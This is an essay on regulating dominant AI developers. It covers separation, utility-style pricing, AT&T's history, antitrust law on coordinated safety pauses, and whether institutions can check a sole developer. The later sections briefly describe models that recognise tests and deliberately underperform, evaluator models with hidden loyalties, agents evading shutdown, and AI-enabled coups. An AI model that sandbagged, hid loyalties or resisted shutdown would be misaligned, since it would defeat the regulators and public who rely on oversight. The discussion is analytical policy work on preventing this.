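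Which companies a separation rule affected would depend on which layers it separated. One option in the AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* would bar cloud companies from selling foundation models, so Google would have to give up either Gemini or its cloud business. Separating models from applications would affect OpenAI more, because it would have to give up ChatGPT. A ban on chip designers' investments in labs would mainly affect Nvidia. A government could go further and restrict frontier training to one company that did nothing else.

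Separation has drawbacks. Labs increasingly train a model together with the tools it will use, so two companies might build a worse coding agent than one. If both companies had market power, each would add its own profit margin, and users might pay more than they did before. Labs would also lose cloud companies as investors if the separation covered ownership stakes. The company that kept the model would still be a monopolist if it had been one before.

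Britain tried a milder form with BT, its former state telephone company. Since 2006 BT's network division, Openreach, has had its own staff and offices and has had to serve BT's competitors on equal terms. Ten years later the regulator, Ofcom, found that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's investment decisions, and BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company under BT's ownership. The result suggests that separating divisions within a company can help, but a regulator has to keep checking who makes the large decisions. The same would be true of a lab that promised to keep its model and application teams apart.

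### Setting prices as for a utility

Neither equal treatment nor separation limits what a monopolist charges. Utility regulation does. A public commission decides how much revenue the company needs to cover its costs and pay its investors, then sets prices to produce that amount:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (permitted return × invested capital)

A hypothetical lab spends $20 billion a year on staff, electricity and other running costs. Its chips and buildings lose $40 billion in value each year. Investors have $200 billion in the business, and the commission permits a return of 8 per cent.

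$20 billion + $40 billion + (8% × $200 billion) = $76 billion

If the lab expects to sell 38 quadrillion tokens, the average price would be $2 per million. The commission could let hospitals pay less than advertisers, but total revenue would have to come to about $76 billion.

The formula has one advantage for safety. An unregulated lab that spends another $1 billion on testing may have to take the money out of its profits. A regulated lab can count it as an operating cost and recover it from customers, if the commission agrees that the testing was worthwhile.

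Regulating the lab's rate of return also gives it a reason to waste capital. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a regulated company will use too much capital if its permitted return is higher than its cost of capital. If the lab is allowed 8 per cent when investors would have accepted 7, the extra percentage point on $200 billion is worth $2 billion a year to its owners, and the amount rises whenever the lab builds more.

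If the lab needs more capacity, it could buy $10 billion of chips that last five years, or hire engineers for $1.5 billion a year to make its software more efficient. The chips cost $2.7 billion a year ($2 billion in depreciation and $700 million for the capital), so the engineers are much cheaper. But the lab earns no profit on engineers' salaries, whereas the chips bring its owners $100 million a year on top of the cost of capital. If it buys the chips, its customers pay $2.8 billion a year instead of $1.5 billion for the same capacity.

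Commissions can refuse to count investments they consider unnecessary, but only if they can recognise them. Studies of American power plants in the 1970s disagreed about how large the effect was in practice. The problem could be worse in AI, because a lab can nearly always find a use for more computing power and an outsider would struggle to prove that an experiment was wasteful.

### AT&T and its regulators

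The longest American test of a regulated private monopoly is AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network for about 70 years. In 1913, facing an antitrust suit, the company promised the attorney general in a letter that it would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, let independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without official approval. In return, the government left the rest of AT&T intact. The promise on acquisitions did not last, because in 1921 Congress let regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law. By the 1930s, AT&T had about four-fifths of American telephones.

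The federal government took control of the telephone network for a year from August 1918, but left AT&T's managers in charge and approved higher long-distance rates. After that, state commissions set local prices, and from 1934 the new FCC supervised calls between states.

These regulators depended heavily on AT&T's figures. The company's local subsidiaries bought nearly all their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric. Paying more for it increased their invested capital, which let them charge callers more. Few outside manufacturers sold comparable equipment in large quantities, so regulators often relied on AT&T's price comparisons. Regulators would have the same difficulty with a lab that designed its own chips and rented them to itself.

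For three decades the FCC mostly negotiated long-distance rates with AT&T in private, and began its first full public investigation of them only in 1965. In December 1971 it announced that it lacked the staff to finish examining the company's costs, then changed its mind after public criticism. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T later testified that the commission had never been able to enforce the law against the company effectively. Their testimony is strong evidence because they were describing their own agency's failure.

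AT&T's customers benefited in some ways. More than nine in ten American homes had a telephone by 1980. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor and developed the Unix operating system. A secure monopoly can fund research that takes a long time to pay off, although AT&T was slow to adopt inventions that threatened its existing equipment.

The Defense Department twice tried to protect AT&T from a lawsuit that the Justice Department filed in 1949 to make it sell Western Electric. AT&T was then building anti-aircraft missiles and had agreed to manage Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. During the Korean War the defense secretary, Robert Lovett, asked for the case to be postponed. His successor, Charles Wilson, wrote to the attorney general in 1953 that breaking up the company would harm national defence. A congressional inquiry later found that AT&T had helped draft the letter.

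The case ended in a 1956 decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric. AT&T had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications and government work, which kept it from selling computers. It also had to license its existing patents to other American companies, nearly all of them without charge.

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, accusing AT&T of using its control of local lines to obstruct competitors in long-distance service and equipment. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the administration to drop the case because the military relied on a single integrated network. William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, refused. AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies at the start of 1984. It kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent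 in 1984 to less than 60 per cent ten years later.

The military depended on AT&T both times, but the company's argument that only its existing structure could serve the country was weak both times. Military communications continued after the break-up. The law was much the same in 1981 as in 1953, and the outcome was different because of Baxter's refusal. Today, a president who can dismiss regulators and prosecutors at will could more easily settle such a dispute in the company's favour. Such a president could also turn against the company, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows.

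### What happened to innovation

Economists have used both settlements to test whether restraining a monopolist encourages others to innovate. Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer studied the 1956 decree in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). The decree covered 7,820 AT&T patents, about 1.3 per cent of US patents then in force. They compared how often other companies' new patents cited these patents and a matched group from the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit.

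Watzinger and colleagues found that citations to AT&T's patents rose by 17 per cent relative to the matched patents in the first five years after the decree. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase, which occurred only outside telephone equipment, in fields such as electronics. They suggest that free patents were useless to telephone equipment manufacturers because AT&T's subsidiaries still bought from Western Electric.

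In a 2022 paper, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared telecommunications patents with patents in other fields before and after the 1984 break-up of AT&T. Telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by 19 per cent, and companies unrelated to AT&T were responsible for the increase. AT&T's successor companies patented less, but their number of top inventions did not fall.

The 1956 result is more convincing because each AT&T patent has a close match. Fibre optics, digital switches and changes in patent law all arrived around the time of the break-up, and no comparison can fully remove their effects. Patents are also an imperfect measure, since a company may patent more to protect itself from lawsuits. Still, the two studies together support the conclusion that sharing a monopolist's technology helps its direct competitors little if the monopolist still controls their route to customers.

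For AI, this suggests that making a dominant lab publish its methods would help drug designers and robotics companies more than rival labs, unless the government also gave those labs access to the phones and cloud services that reach users. Even then, a rival would need the computing power to train a model, which a patent licence does not provide.

### The risk of entrenching the incumbent

AT&T's history also supports the main objection to utility regulation, that it can protect the company it is supposed to restrain. Regulators wanted AT&T to provide cheap local service and feared that newcomers would take its most profitable customers. MCI applied to the FCC in 1963 to offer private lines between Chicago and St Louis and did not get permission until 1969. A commission that had guaranteed a lab an 8 per cent return might likewise be reluctant to let a cheaper competitor leave billions of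 dollars of the lab's chips idle.

This objection applies less to the gatekeeper rules. They cover only designated companies, so newcomers have no compliance costs, and British designations expire unless the CMA renews them. A legislature could write a utility law the same way, granting no exclusive licence and ending the regulation automatically if strong competitors appeared. The objection is therefore decisive against regulating prices while several labs compete, but much weaker against regulating a lab that already has no close rival.

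### Products that change faster than the rules

Price regulation also fits AI poorly in practice because costs and products can change faster than regulators set prices. American commissions often take about a year to set a utility's rates. If a lab's costs halve every eight months, a price that was right at the start of the year will be nearly three times the right price by the end. The product changes too, and a token from a new model may be worth many from an old one.

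When Britain privatised BT in 1984, it capped average price rises at three percentage points below inflation and let the company keep anything it saved beyond that. Such a cap encourages a company to cut costs without encouraging it to overbuild. For a lab whose costs halved every eight months, the regulator would have to require price cuts of about 65 per cent a year, and a modest error in that forecast could either ruin the lab or leave it with enormous profits. The lab could also save money by cutting back on safety tests, so the regulator would have to set minimum standards for those as well.

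Equal-treatment rules work better when conditions change, because the regulator can compare the service that two customers receive today without predicting next year's costs. In this respect, the European rules seem to fall somewhere between equal treatment and regulation based on forecast costs. Their categories predate ChatGPT, and Kirkwood reports the Commission's view that the DMA cannot solve every competition problem in AI. Some respondents to the Commission's review thought that enforcing the existing duties was enough, others wanted a new category for generative AI, and a smaller group considered any regulation premature.

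### Forced access and security

Google's main objection to the Android decisions is that they could endanger users. An assistant that can listen for a voice command, read notifications and act inside a banking app could do great damage if its maker were careless or dishonest. The danger is greater with frontier models, because a lab that had to serve every customer equally might have to sell someone it distrusted access to a model capable of powerful cyberattacks. Customers could also use the model's answers to train a copy.

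For decades AT&T used a similar argument to justify forbidding customers to attach other companies' devices to its telephones. In 1955 the FCC agreed that even the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece, could harm the service. A federal court overturned that decision the following year. In 1968 the FCC struck down the general ban in a case about the Carterfone, which linked telephones to two-way radios. AT&T then required customers to connect outside equipment through a protective device that it supplied. In 1970 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that uncontrolled connections could damage the network, but that a certification scheme could prevent this. From the late 1970s, manufacturers could register equipment that met technical standards, and customers could plug it in directly.

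The comparison supports letting someone other than the dominant company decide what is dangerous. The DMA partly does this, since Google may take only strictly necessary and proportionate security measures and must justify them. But a misused frontier model might help someone attack a hospital, a more serious harm than the disrupted lines a faulty telephone could cause at worst. Labs should therefore be allowed to refuse customers who fail published security checks, with a quick appeal to the regulator.

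An access duty should also apply only to models a lab already sells or uses in its own commercial products. Otherwise, a lab that withheld a model because it was dangerous would have to release it. The drawback is that a lab could keep its best model for internal research without having to give competitors access to it.

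## Competition law and agreements to slow development

Competition limits what any one lab can do, because customers and governments can turn to another. It can also push every lab to cut its safety work. Suppose two labs each want three more months to test a new model. If both wait, neither loses customers, but if only one waits, it loses $2 billion of business to the other. Each therefore releases early, although both would prefer to wait together. An agreement to wait would solve the problem, but competition law may treat it as a cartel.

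Public appeals have not persuaded labs to slow down on their own. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

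### What the two laws forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The claimant must first show substantial harm to competition, and the companies can reply that the agreement also helps competition. The claimant can then show that a less harmful agreement would have brought the same benefit. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering any justification, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

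Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It also contains an exception that can in principle permit any such agreement. To qualify, the companies must prove that their agreement improves production or promotes progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that each restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

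Neither rule stops a lab from slowing down on its own, because both apply only to coordination between companies. If labs coordinate unlawfully, American customers can sue for three times their losses, and the European Commission can fine each lab up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

### Sharing information about dangers

Labs can probably share technical warnings under both laws. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies meant technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans.

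A lab could therefore warn its competitors that a certain kind of prompt makes models help with nerve agents. Adding that it had postponed its next model until March would carry much more legal risk, because the others could then relax their own schedules. European law makes a similar distinction. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for an infringement if competitors use it to remove uncertainty about what they will do. The outcome depends mainly on whether the labs discuss the danger or their own plans. These are harder to separate in AI than in cybersecurity, because a warning about what an unreleased model can do also reveals how good the model is.

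Lawyers at the labs have been cautious. The Frontier Model Forum is a safety association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a company trains a copy on another model's answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites this as evidence that the law deters useful cooperation, though its authors' institute also advised the sponsors of a bill that would change the law. OpenAI sees less of an obstacle. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. For this kind of cooperation, clear guidance would probably be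 enough.

### Adopting a common safety test

American courts usually judge industry standards under the rule of reason, but companies can abuse such standards. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. A safety test for AI could exclude competitors in a similar way. If the test required developers to monitor every user's requests, even a harmless open-weight model would fail.

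A court would ask who wrote the test, whether technical evidence supported each requirement and whether a company could ignore the test. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines set similar criteria. A standard is generally acceptable if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. An agreement to run the same test and publish the scores should be lawful in both systems. If the labs also promise not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to a conditional delay, and the legal risk rises sharply.

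A common standard can also become a limit that companies agree not to exceed. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, paid nothing. The Commission did not object to the companies standardising the filler necks of the cleaning-fluid tanks. Labs could likewise agree on how to measure a danger while remaining free to do better than the minimum. This would preserve what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

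### Jointly delaying more capable models

An agreement to postpone better models is the riskiest of these in the United States, because a court could treat it as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. The labs would struggle to justify it even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient about frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the labs. That distinction is sensible, but a lab's lawyers could not rely on it.

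The legal risk of an agreement to pause development depends on its form. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. Felstead compares several versions and sees little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, more if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the most if they promise one another to stop. The promises, inspections and penalties that would make a pause reliable are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement.

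European law leaves more room for agreements to slow development. In 1999, the Commission allowed washing-machine makers that together accounted for nearly all European sales to agree to stop producing their least efficient models. It found that the environmental benefit was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. The makers still competed on price and every other feature of their machines.

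Labs could argue that a delay protects their customers along with everyone else. They would have to show evidence of a specific danger, that no milder measure would work, and that the delay would end once they had fixed the problem. A three-month delay to fix a model that helps people make pathogens might qualify. An open-ended limit on computing power probably would not, because capability is one of the main things labs compete on.

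### The 2026 request and the replies

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to development. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the limits could cover training computation and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

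FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that the leading labs were seeking both permission to cooperate and rules that newcomers could not afford to follow. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and said that President Trump would set AI policy, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

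Stanley Woodward, who runs antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, was more open. On 17 September he said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and he offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said no lab had asked for a meeting.

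The EU's competition chief said that competition between AI companies reduces risk, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Competition does reduce the risk of depending on a single lab, since a hospital can drop an unreliable model only if another is available. The argument is less convincing for a model that helps people build weapons, because the victims are not the lab's customers and cannot punish it by switching to a competitor.

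### The bill in Congress

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced a narrower exemption on 23 July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect information sharing and joint delays if they concern one of six kinds of risk, including theft by China, help with weapons and loss of human control over a model. The labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. They would also have to notify the head of the Antitrust Division in writing before a delay.

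The bill's protections for outsiders are weaker than they look. The labs need only give notice, so they could begin a delay before the Justice Department had approved it. The notice is secret, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Sen. Schiff's office, says that price-fixing and boycotts stay illegal, but the bill's clause on this refers only to information sharing. A court would probably reject a boycott disguised as a delay, because safety would not be its only substantial purpose. Congress should still extend the clause to delays. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase overall risk.

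Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* says a Senate vote to begin debate on that bill failed in July, and the Senate had still not begun debate when Congress left for the elections. No exemption appears to have become law by early December, and Schiff's separate bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. He could reintroduce it with better prospects, since his party will then control both houses.

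The agencies do not appear to have issued new antitrust guidance for labs either. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and spent part of 2026 collecting comments on a replacement. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance for companies on using AI lawfully, but said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

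### Three ways to permit a slowdown

| Route | Who supervises | How it protects outsiders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with an expiry date | Courts if someone sues, and the legislature at renewal | Limits written into the law, and suits over anything beyond them | Companies that benefit will lobby to renew it |
| Clearance letter | The competition authority | Publication, and the right to sue despite the letter | Little certainty for labs, and a risk of political favour |
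| Government order | An agency, ideally with a judge's approval | The same rule for every lab that poses the same danger | Officials may act too late or against a lab they dislike |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law for ten years when they shared information about cyber threats, and Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026. In November, 35 business associations asked for another extension, to 2035. The expiry date makes Congress reconsider the law, but the companies that use it are much better organised than anyone it might harm. Schiff's bill has no expiry date. An exemption for AI should last perhaps two years, because today's labs and risks may be unrecognisable in ten.

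A clearance letter states whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge a plan that companies have described to it. The department normally publishes the plan and its answer. The letter does not stop states, customers or competitors from suing, which protects outsiders but may deter labs from acting. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, but faster review is possible. In March 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer pandemic-related requests within a week.

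A more serious problem is that the people writing the letters may not be independent. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reports that Woodward said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail*, citing anonymous sources, reports that he often steered corporate criminal cases against the advice of career prosecutors. Anthropic, for example, might doubt that it would get a fair answer.

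The Defense Production Act offers a more public kind of clearance. The president can start a voluntary agreement between competitors, but the attorney general must find that national defence requires it and that no less restrictive arrangement would do. The government ordinarily publishes the agreement and reports on it to Congress every year. The Trump administration has used this power for munitions and nuclear fuel, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. The administration is unlikely to use it for an AI slowdown while President Trump dismisses the danger as "a hoax".

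A government-ordered slowdown avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey a binding law have not conspired. Under a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu describes a House bill that would instead let the homeland security secretary decide, after consulting other officials. The triggers would include a model's attempts to evade shutdown, or conduct that killed at least ten people.

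The judge's role makes Anthropic's version harder to misuse for political ends. But both bills are designed to stop a dangerous model and would not slow frontier development as a whole. If a judge halted one lab's model while competitors continued with similar ones, the order would mainly change which lab was ahead. To slow development generally, legislators would have to set a capability threshold at which every developer must stop.

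### Whether an exemption would protect today's leaders

Ferguson's suspicion has support outside the Trump administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under the protection of a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the regulation that Amodei wants alongside the waiver.

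Whether a slowdown entrenches the leading labs depends on whom it binds. If only the leaders stop for six months, a newcomer that was six months behind catches up, so an exemption that lets the leaders restrain only themselves does little to entrench them. If a law stops everyone, the newcomer stays six months behind companies that already have most of the customers. Ferguson's objection is therefore strongest against an exemption combined with rules for the whole industry.

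Even a voluntary pause could be profitable for the leading labs if they were far enough ahead. They would save some of the billions they spend on research and keep selling their existing models. The price of a given capability might also fall more slowly. If a pause prevented the price from halving, customers would pay twice as much as they would have without it. A lab could have a sincere safety reason for a pause and still profit from it, which makes a test based on the company's purpose hard to apply.

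Supporters of an exemption could reply that public supervision and open membership would prevent abuse. Open membership is valuable for sharing warnings about dangers, but much less useful for agreeing on a delay. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members, and a small developer needs to know about a new way of stealing models as much as Google does. But a newcomer gains little from the right to join an agreement to delay development. It needs a right to stay out without losing access to chips, cloud services or safety information. That right matters because Google, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the forum and also rent computing power to other developers.

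Government supervision would help more if the public could see it. Labs should have to publish the reason for each delay and its length, omitting only dangerous technical details. A judge could approve each delay for up to three months and hear objections from customers and competitors. Under those conditions, an exemption for short delays would be unlikely to entrench any lab's market position. The broad exemption that the companies reportedly sought in October would be much harder to justify, especially while the officials supervising it answer to a president who can reward or punish individual labs.

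## Whether these institutions can check a single dominant developer

Most remedies for a powerful lab depend at some point on its competitors. Customers can switch to a competitor, officials can compare its reports with the leader's, and a government can buy from it while punishing the leader. The claim that ordinary institutions could still check a developer with no close rival, whether a private lab or a state project, has five premises: (1) the regulator can see what the developer does, (2) it can understand what it sees, (3) it can act in time, (4) the state can bear the consequences of using its sanctions even though it depends on the developer, and (5) the developer and any government behind it obey.

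The claim fails if any of these five conditions is false. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and the chances were independent, all five would be true only about a third of the time. The chances are not independent, since a regulator that cannot understand a model will probably also act late. Even so, institutions could probably be fairly good at each task and still fail overall.

### Seeing what the developer does

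A regulator could detect large training runs fairly easily, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that an Energy Department laboratory could develop ways to detect unauthorised runs from their energy use and to find undeclared data centres remotely. The proposal concerns international agreements, but a domestic regulator could use the same methods. The regulator would learn that a lab was training a model, but not what the model could do or how the lab used it.

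Officials have often depended on outsiders for that kind of information, as they did with several of the 2026 incidents. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson note in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) that without rival labs, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. A lab with no rivals would also have less reason to sell its best model, so outside researchers might have nothing to test.

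The lab's own staff would then be the main source of information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that perhaps one to ten people would control an AI system far more capable than humans if a private company built it under current conditions. The number is a guess, but ten people can keep a secret much more easily than a thousand engineers.

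*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests creating independent oversight bodies with subpoena power. A subpoena helps investigators who already suspect something. To find grounds for suspicion, they would need continuous access to the lab's logs and their own staff on site, which none of the frontier AI laws requires.

### Understanding what they see

Officials regularly supervise people who know more than they do. A bank examiner may be a poor trader, but she can follow a trader's explanation and notice when it makes no sense. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers what would happen if people gave authority to an AI system far more capable than themselves. It examines six existing arrangements and finds that their checks work when the difference in ability is limited, partly because the overseers can evaluate the information they receive. If such a system wrote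 a lab's plans and explanations, a regulator might be unable to evaluate them.

Nuclear regulators deal with complexity by making the operator prove that its reactor is safe. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, American reactors must be designed so that engineers expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this partly from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. AI developers have no such figures, and nobody can yet write a complete safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) for models much more advanced than today's. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

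Few people could judge such a case. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. A good publication record in machine learning would therefore not be enough to qualify someone for a safety board.

A regulator could use AI to read the developer's records and test its models. If several developers were at the frontier, it could use one developer's model to examine another's. With only one, the most capable model for the job would come from the developer under inspection, and might share any hidden flaw or loyalty that the developer had built into the models being tested. An older model that outsiders had studied for years would be safer. It could probably check a mathematical proof or search logs for known kinds of misconduct, but it might miss a deception that only a better model could devise. The assumption that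 the regulator can understand the developer is therefore reasonable for today's models but doubtful for a developer years ahead of everyone else.

### Acting in time

The government waited 58 months from its complaint against Google's search engine to the judge's remedy. One way to judge that delay is to compare it with the pace of AI progress. METR measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its data since 2019 suggested that this task length doubled about every seven months, while more recent estimates, including one from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time closer to four months.

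| Action | Time taken | Doublings at seven months | Doublings at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search case, from complaint to remedy | 58 months | About 8 | About 15 |
| First EU gatekeeper investigations, from opening to fines | 13 months | About 2 | About 3 |
| WhatsApp case, from opening to interim order | 6 months | About 1 | About 1.5 |
| Anthropic's California suit, from filing to suspension of the measures | 17 days | About 0.1 | About 0.1 |

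If models could manage one-hour tasks on the day of the Google complaint, by the day of the remedy they could manage tasks that take about two months at the slower pace, or more than eleven years at the faster pace. This illustration assumes that the doubling continues at a steady pace, although nobody has tested models on tasks that take years. It also treats task length as a measure of power over the public and assumes that the regulator achieves nothing before the final remedy.

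The faster cases show that courts and regulators are not always slow, but the conduct in those cases was already known. Meta had published the contract terms that shut its competitors out of WhatsApp, and Anthropic knew what the government had done to it. A regulator that first had to discover a secret use of an unreleased model would spend most of its time investigating before it could file anything.

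Even an order issued the same day could come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency off switches and rollbacks (which undo a system's actions) may not work. For example, turning off an agent will not retrieve data it has already copied to outside computers.

A better rule would require the developer to get approval before it trains a much larger model or gives a model new capabilities. If the regulator is slow, the developer has to wait, whereas under competition law the harm continues until the case ends. But a cautious regulator could delay a useful medical model for months. Everyone who wanted that model would press for quick approval, so the law would need a deadline and a default decision that applies if the regulator misses it. The default could be approval for ordinary updates,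 but should be refusal for a large increase in capability.

### Punishing a developer the state needs

The European Commission's usual maximum fine under the AI Act is 3 per cent of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. A sole developer with annual revenue of $100 billion could pay $3 billion and keep operating. Suspending its model would hurt it much more, but would also hurt the state.

Suppose that hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces use the model every day, and that doing without it for three months would cost the state $30 billion in delays and extra staff. A government that weighs only expected costs will suspend the model if

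*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a disaster during those three months, *H* is the harm it would do and *C* is the cost of the suspension. If experts put the chance at 1 per cent, the disaster would have to cost more than $3 trillion to justify a suspension. If a second supplier could take over four-fifths of the work, the suspension would cost only $6 billion, and a possible disaster of $600 billion would be enough.

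These figures are invented, and they put a price on deaths that many people would not accept. But the ratio between them shows how dependence weakens a sanction. The lab's executives can do the same calculation, so they know that the state will ignore dangers it would act on if it had another supplier. They might also suspect that officials will describe a 5 per cent danger as a 1 per cent one, because officials who admitted the higher figure would have to act.

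A regulator has more freedom over a model still in training, because nobody depends on it yet. The regulator could refuse to approve the next training run, limit the lab's supply of new chips or penalise the managers responsible, all without touching the existing service. Banning sales of the new model would not be enough, since the lab could still use it internally to extend its lead. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the White House task force's warning to labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A lab that the government could not do without would have good reason to doubt that warning unless the law set out penalties that left the existing service running.

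The government can also take over a private lab. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a company less likely than a government to turn a large lead into control of the world, because the company's own government starts with far more force and can seize it. The threat of seizure is fairly credible, since the model could keep running under new managers. But although seizure is the most effective sanction against a private lab, some of the engineers might leave, and the lab would become a state-owned developer with no rival.

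### Whether anyone has to obey

Courts rely on other people to carry out their orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, lawmakers got in and voted to end it within hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who made little effort to carry out their orders. A leader who wants to ignore the law needs the help of thousands of people, any of whom can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist.

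In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need for human cooperation. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could secretly make its models loyal to himself, so that military robots passed every security test and then helped him seize power. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

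Employees can check a company's leadership by threatening to leave. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within five days. The threat worked because OpenAI would have been worth little without them. They could have used the same power against an executive who broke the law, but if AI did most of the research, the executive could let them leave.

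The argument about coups depends on AI replacing people in much more than office work. Soldiers, prison guards and repair crews do physical jobs that today's models cannot do, and armies usually adopt new equipment slowly. A careful government could also make AI a better check than people are. An officer may carry out an illegal order out of fear, but engineers could train a military system to refuse every illegal order, if they could verify that the training had worked.

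Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers is impossible if only one developer can supply a good enough model. That leaves the audits, which depend on the regulator being able to see and understand what it is testing. If AI ever makes human cooperation unnecessary, which is uncertain, legal powers over the developer will be much less effective.

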